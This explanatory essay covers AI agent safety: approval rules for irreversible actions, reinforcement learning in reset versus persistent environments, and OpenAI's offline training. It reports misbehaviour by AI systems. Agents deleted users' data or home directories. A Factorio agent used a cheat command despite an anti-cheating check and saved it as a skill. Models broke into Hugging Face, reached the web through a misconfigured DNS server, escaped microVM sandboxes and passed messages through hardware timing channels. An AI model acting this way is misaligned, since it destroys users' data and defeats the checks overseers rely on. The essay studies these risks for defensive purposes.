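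Coding tools already do some of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project run without a check partly because the user can review them through version control. By default, auto mode blocks production migrations, the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, and force pushes, which can overwrite a shared git history. The rules also cover leaks, which a system that graded actions only by whether data can be restored would miss.

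If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% held for the shop, it would have to check about 8 actions in 1,000. But a short list of prompts isn't enough by itself, because the paid testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The shop could add an automatic check, hold emails in an outbox, or let the agent refund up to £50 without asking.

Somebody also has to decide which actions are reversible, and the agent doing the work is a poor choice. PocketOS's agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training a model to finish tasks gives it an incentive to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

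The maker of a coding tool can classify common commands by whether they can be undone, but it doesn't know how each customer's systems are set up. Claude Code normally allows a push to the project's main branch. In many projects a later commit can undo the push, but if a customer's release system publishes everything on the main branch, the push may run a migration on the live database.

A second model can take more of the situation into account, but in Anthropic's March test it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to rather than because it overlooked the danger. Users can also state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the second model will enforce it. But Claude Code may lose that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must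 be guaranteed.

The developer who connects an agent to an outside service often knows best whether the service allows cancellations. Claude Code lets a tool's developer mark it as requiring the user's approval, and in auto mode the user is still prompted even if they have set a rule allowing the tool.

The people who run the shop's systems should keep the final list of which actions can be undone, because only they know whether the backups work. They should start from the tool's default rules and treat any action they haven't tested undoing as irreversible. They also have to revise the list when the means of undoing actions change, for example when the shop moves to a database plan that keeps a shorter history.

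## Training agents on environments that reset or on state that persists

Permissions limit an agent's actions, but training also affects which actions it tries. Companies train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the behavior in the better attempts more likely. Each attempt usually runs in its own sandbox, which the software deletes afterwards, so damage the agent does during training usually doesn't last.

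### Eight attempts from one starting state

Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose the task is to add `preferred_language` to a copy of the shop's customer table. The software starts eight attempts, and the grader gives 1 to those that pass the tests and 0 to the others. If five pass, the average is 0.625, and each attempt's adjustment depends on its distance from that average:

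- Passing attempts: 1 − 0.625 = +0.375
- Failing attempts: 0 − 0.625 = −0.625

The software makes the actions in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. This works only if the differences in score come from the agent's actions.

If the attempts shared one database, the first would add the column and the others might get an error because it already existed. One attempt could also empty the customer table just before an attempt with correct code ran its tests. The correct attempt would then score 0, the average would fall to 0.5, and the correct attempt's adjustment would change from +0.375 to −0.5, so the model would learn to avoid correct code. If the attempt that emptied the table had already passed its own tests, its adjustment would rise to +0.5.

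Each attempt therefore needs a separate copy of the same state. According to Dong and colleagues, one training step can need from tens to the low hundreds of copies. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that resetting a sandbox takes seconds to minutes. Copy-on-write also speeds up this work. DeltaBox forked up to 64 attempts from one prepared process, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per fork.

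### What an agent may never find out

Suppose the agent adds 50 fake customers to test the order emails and doesn't remove them. In training, the tests pass, the software deletes the database and the attempt scores 1. In the live shop, the fake customers would distort the sales reports and receive every newsletter. An attempt that removed them would also score 1, so training gives the agent no incentive to clean up, and may discourage it if cleaning up sometimes causes an error.

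The mismatch hypothesis is that an agent that has only worked in disposable environments may be careless in ones that last, because it has never had to deal with the later consequences of a careless write.

The reset is only part of the cause, since the grader also checks nothing after the tests finish. A grader that inspected the customer table before the reset would find the fake customers, but only if its author had thought to check for them.

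There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Language models are trained on many accounts of deleted databases, so they may have learned about the danger without encountering it in a training environment. Companies also train models to avoid harmful actions.

### Experiments on destructive actions

The most direct evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports that Codex models were more likely to try to destroy data when a user's edits appeared during a task. That fits the hypothesis, because an agent that has always worked alone might treat any change it didn't make as a fault to remove. OpenAI doesn't say that this was the cause.

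OpenAI's remedy was to add a simulated user that made conflicting edits during training, and to reward the model for leaving those edits alone. The training attempts could still start from a fresh copy.

A later model, GPT-5.6, nevertheless deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox, The Decoder reported. The model tried to overwrite `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the path to the user's home directory, and accidentally deleted the whole directory. In a disposable container that directory rarely contains anything valuable, so the same mistake in training might have been penalized very little. But training may not be the cause, since OpenAI called it an honest mistake and people make similar mistakes in shell scripts.

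Some results count against a strong form of the hypothesis. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), one language model simulated the agent's tools and another scored its actions for safety and helpfulness. Safety training shifted the agents strongly towards safe behaviour even though no real data was at risk, so an agent can apparently learn caution from simulated consequences. However, a simulated tool can cause only the kinds of damage that the model simulating it generates.

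The caution may also fail to carry over to new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models to ask for confirmation before risky actions. Models that never saw labels describing what each tool does tied the habit to tool names and lost much of it when given new tools. Such an agent might ask before using `delete_customer` but not `purge_record`. One of the paper's training recipes therefore puts the labels in the tool descriptions.

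None of these experiments compares otherwise identical agents trained with and without resets, so the hypothesis is plausible but nobody has isolated the effect. The effect may also matter less as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic test environments.

### Making deployment look like training

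One response is to leave the training alone and give the deployed agent a fresh copy too. OpenAI's first cloud version of Codex worked this way. According to the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a variety of environments, then ran each customer's agent in its own container, with the customer's code already loaded and no internet access.

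Customers soon wanted an environment less restricted than a training sandbox. An agent may find halfway through a task that it needs a library the developer forgot to install, and it can't download the library without network access. OpenAI now lets users choose which sites the agent can reach in each project, but keeps network access off by default.

Even if the copy is perfect, deployment stops resembling training when the agent finishes, because the training software discards the agent's work and the shop keeps it. If the shop merges the agent's data, the 50 fake customers go into production, and they won't cause a merge conflict because nobody else has edited them. Emails and payments leave the copy before any merge, as soon as the agent sends them.

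Some tasks can't be done in a copy, because their purpose is to change the live system. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that files official tax returns. It can prepare a return in a branch, but it has to file the real one to finish the job.

Repairing an outage is harder still, since the fault may not exist in the copy. Suppose the shop's checkout freezes because a stuck program is holding a lock on the orders table. The agent creates a database branch, which has its own server and starts with no connections, so nothing holds the lock and the checkout works there. To fix production, the agent has to end the stuck program's connection, which it will never have done before if it has worked only in fresh copies. If it picks the wrong connection, it may interrupt the email worker or cancel an order that a customer is placing.

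### Learning without resets

The opposite response is to make training more like deployment, with state that persists from one task to the next and changes while the agent works.

Robotics researchers have studied part of this problem for years, because software can't reset a physical room. If a robot knocks a block off the table, somebody has to pick it up before the next attempt. Reset-free reinforcement learning tries to avoid this manual work. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do the task and a second to return everything to the starting state. The second policy also estimated its chance of success. If the estimate fell too low, the robot abandoned the attempt and went back while it still could.

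The shop's agent could learn something similar, such as stopping before it dropped a column it couldn't restore. But the estimate comes from experience, so the agent has to get stuck a few times before it learns what to avoid, which is acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a live customer table.

Some simulated environments for language-model agents change during a task but reset afterwards. Gaia2, which Meta released in 2025, imitates a phone with email, messages and a calendar. Its clock keeps running while the agent works, so a friend might cancel a dinner while the agent is booking the restaurant. But each scenario begins from a prepared state, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next.

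The factory-building computer game Factorio can keep its state for much longer. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a seven-day run in which the agent handled irreversible actions poorly. A destructive reset of the game world cut its completed technologies from five to one, though it eventually completed 24 of 196. The agent improved by saving reusable skills, not by changing the model itself, but the run shows that an agent in a persistent world has to rebuild after a loss.

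Persistent state also preserves bad behavior. In another run, the agent found a command that put resources directly into its machines. It used the command despite a check meant to prevent cheating, then saved it as a skill for later. *Prime Agent* recommends limiting the agent's permissions, checking the state of the world independently and keeping a way to roll back bad skills.

Training on persistent state also has three practical costs.

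**Reproducibility.** When state persists between tasks, an agent may fail its 400th task because of something it did in the 12th. A researcher who wants to reproduce the failure needs the exact state that the previous 399 tasks left behind.

A researcher can run eight one-hour attempts in parallel, each in its own copy, and finish in an hour. In a single persistent shop, the attempts would run one after another and take eight hours, and each would start from whatever state the last one left. This is a serious drawback for research systems, which Bhardwaj says need throughput across parallel attempts above all.

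**Assigning credit.** When a regular customer leaves in week four, the software has to determine which of the agent's earlier actions caused the departure. At 60 actions a day, the first three weeks alone would include 1,260 candidates.

### Forking a company with a past

A simulated company can have a long history and still allow fair comparisons if the training software forks it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this with SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler.

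The agent buys stock every morning for 90 days. It starts each morning with a fresh conversation, but its notes, stock, cash and customers carry over. In some versions, customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less in the following weeks. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, those customers' orders eventually fall by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by turning on "cover", which buys missing items locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

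Only 3 of 16 frontier models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. In 323 simulated quarters where customers reacted to poor deliveries, the agents wrote that falling orders were linked to their own failures 21.4% of the time. They both made that link and protected all their customers within three days 3.7% of the time. Identifying a delayed consequence was not enough to make the agents act on it, which weakens the argument that what a model has read can replace experience.

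To train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, Bansal and colleagues took earlier runs by frontier models and used them as starting points:

1. They chose a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an old run.
2. They replayed the run up to that morning, which restored the stock, cash, customers and notes.
3. They let Qwen continue four times from there to the end of the quarter, with the same random events each time.
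4. They gave a continuation 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't.

In one case, the original run had lost $3,632 by the end of the quarter. The four continuations ended like this:

| Continuation | Result for the quarter | Score | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$2,725 | 1 | +1 |
| Second | −$2,883 | 1 | +1 |
| Third, which turned cover off | −$3,725 | 0 | −1 |
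| Fourth, which ran out of cash | −$3,737 | 0 | −1 |

The adjustment here is a continuation's score minus the group's average, divided by that average. With one success in four, the successful continuation would get +3 and the others −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the group, which happened in half of the 16 groups.

The team also tried scoring by dollars, which worked worse. A crashed continuation counted as a loss of $65,000, which lowered the group's average so much that continuations that didn't crash got large rewards, even if they had done over $3,000 worse than the original run. The share of continuations that finished properly fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the simpler scoring.

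On a business it had never seen, the trained model turned off customers' cover about once a quarter, down from 5.8 times. It lost more than $10,000 in 1 of 12 quarters, down from 3. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of that difference was $1,133, so the improvement could be due to chance. In its written reasoning, the model recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before. Training seems to have changed how consistently it acted, the sort of change the mismatch hypothesis predicts.

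This is still modest evidence. The test covered one simulated business, and training began no earlier than day 60, so it never included a consequence that took more than 30 days to arrive. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting from earlier mornings. They also didn't compare their method with training on separate one-day tasks. The closest they came was in early experiments, where optimising a daily score for restocking single items raised that score but lowered profit over the 90 days.

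A developer could do the same with a simulated shop. The shop would run for a year while agents added columns and fixed bugs without cleaning up after themselves. Whenever the training software needed eight comparable attempts, it would fork the shop. The attempts would all start from the same realistic history, and the software could still discard them afterward.

### Charging the agent for damage found later

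A fork still has to end, and an agent can exploit that. On the last day of the quarter, SMB Bench's buyer could save money by neglecting customers who won't complain until the next quarter. The benchmark prevents this by estimating the orders the wholesaler will lose over the next 28 days because of earlier shortages and subtracting a charge for them. It also writes down stock that the wholesaler can't sell before it spoils.

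For the shop, the grader could let the simulation run for another month after the agent finishes, send the newsletters, close the accounts and deduct points for whatever goes wrong. It should also run the same month without the agent's changes, because some things would have gone wrong anyway. This would catch the fake customers even if nobody had anticipated them, though it adds a month of simulated trading to every attempt.

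A more general idea is to penalise an agent for closing off options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a version in 2018 called relative reachability. For each possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it by doing nothing. Every state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty. Deleting Marie's only record would add a large penalty, while changing a setting that the agent can change back would add almost none. A real shop has too many possible states to list, so a grader would have to approximate the penalty.

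Simpler graders compare the data before and after a task to find unwanted changes, but they can miss some. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) is about side effects that get past the automatic graders of two agent benchmarks. Missed side effects matter more in training than in testing, because an agent rewarded for unnoticed damage will probably do more of it.

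### Why OpenAI stopped training on the live internet

The real world is the most realistic persistent environment, but training unfinished agents in it is risky. *From Reasoning to Agentic* points out that training attempts can send real requests, change files and post to the web. Training can involve so many attempts that even rare accidents become likely. With 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, an accident that happens once in 100,000 attempts would happen about six times.

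Models in development may also be less safe than the ones customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that they may not have finished their safety training.

*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. Before this change, models in internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Shortly afterward, on September 20, 2026, a model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, part of the system that looks up internet addresses, and OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction on live access until it has developed stronger security, though some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

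OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, presents sandboxing during research as the first of several layers of protection. Under the announced rules, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has gone online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

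When OpenAI told its strongest models to try to break out, some escaped by combining several bugs in microVMs. Others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. Such messages would also undermine grouped training, because eight attempts that can signal to one another are no longer independent.

Training on a stored copy of the web protects other people's systems but widens the gap between training and deployment. The agent can read a supplier's price list there, but if it orders 500 teapots by mistake, it receives neither the teapots nor a bill. To learn about that kind of mistake before dealing with a real supplier, the agent needs a simulated supplier that delivers orders and bills for them.
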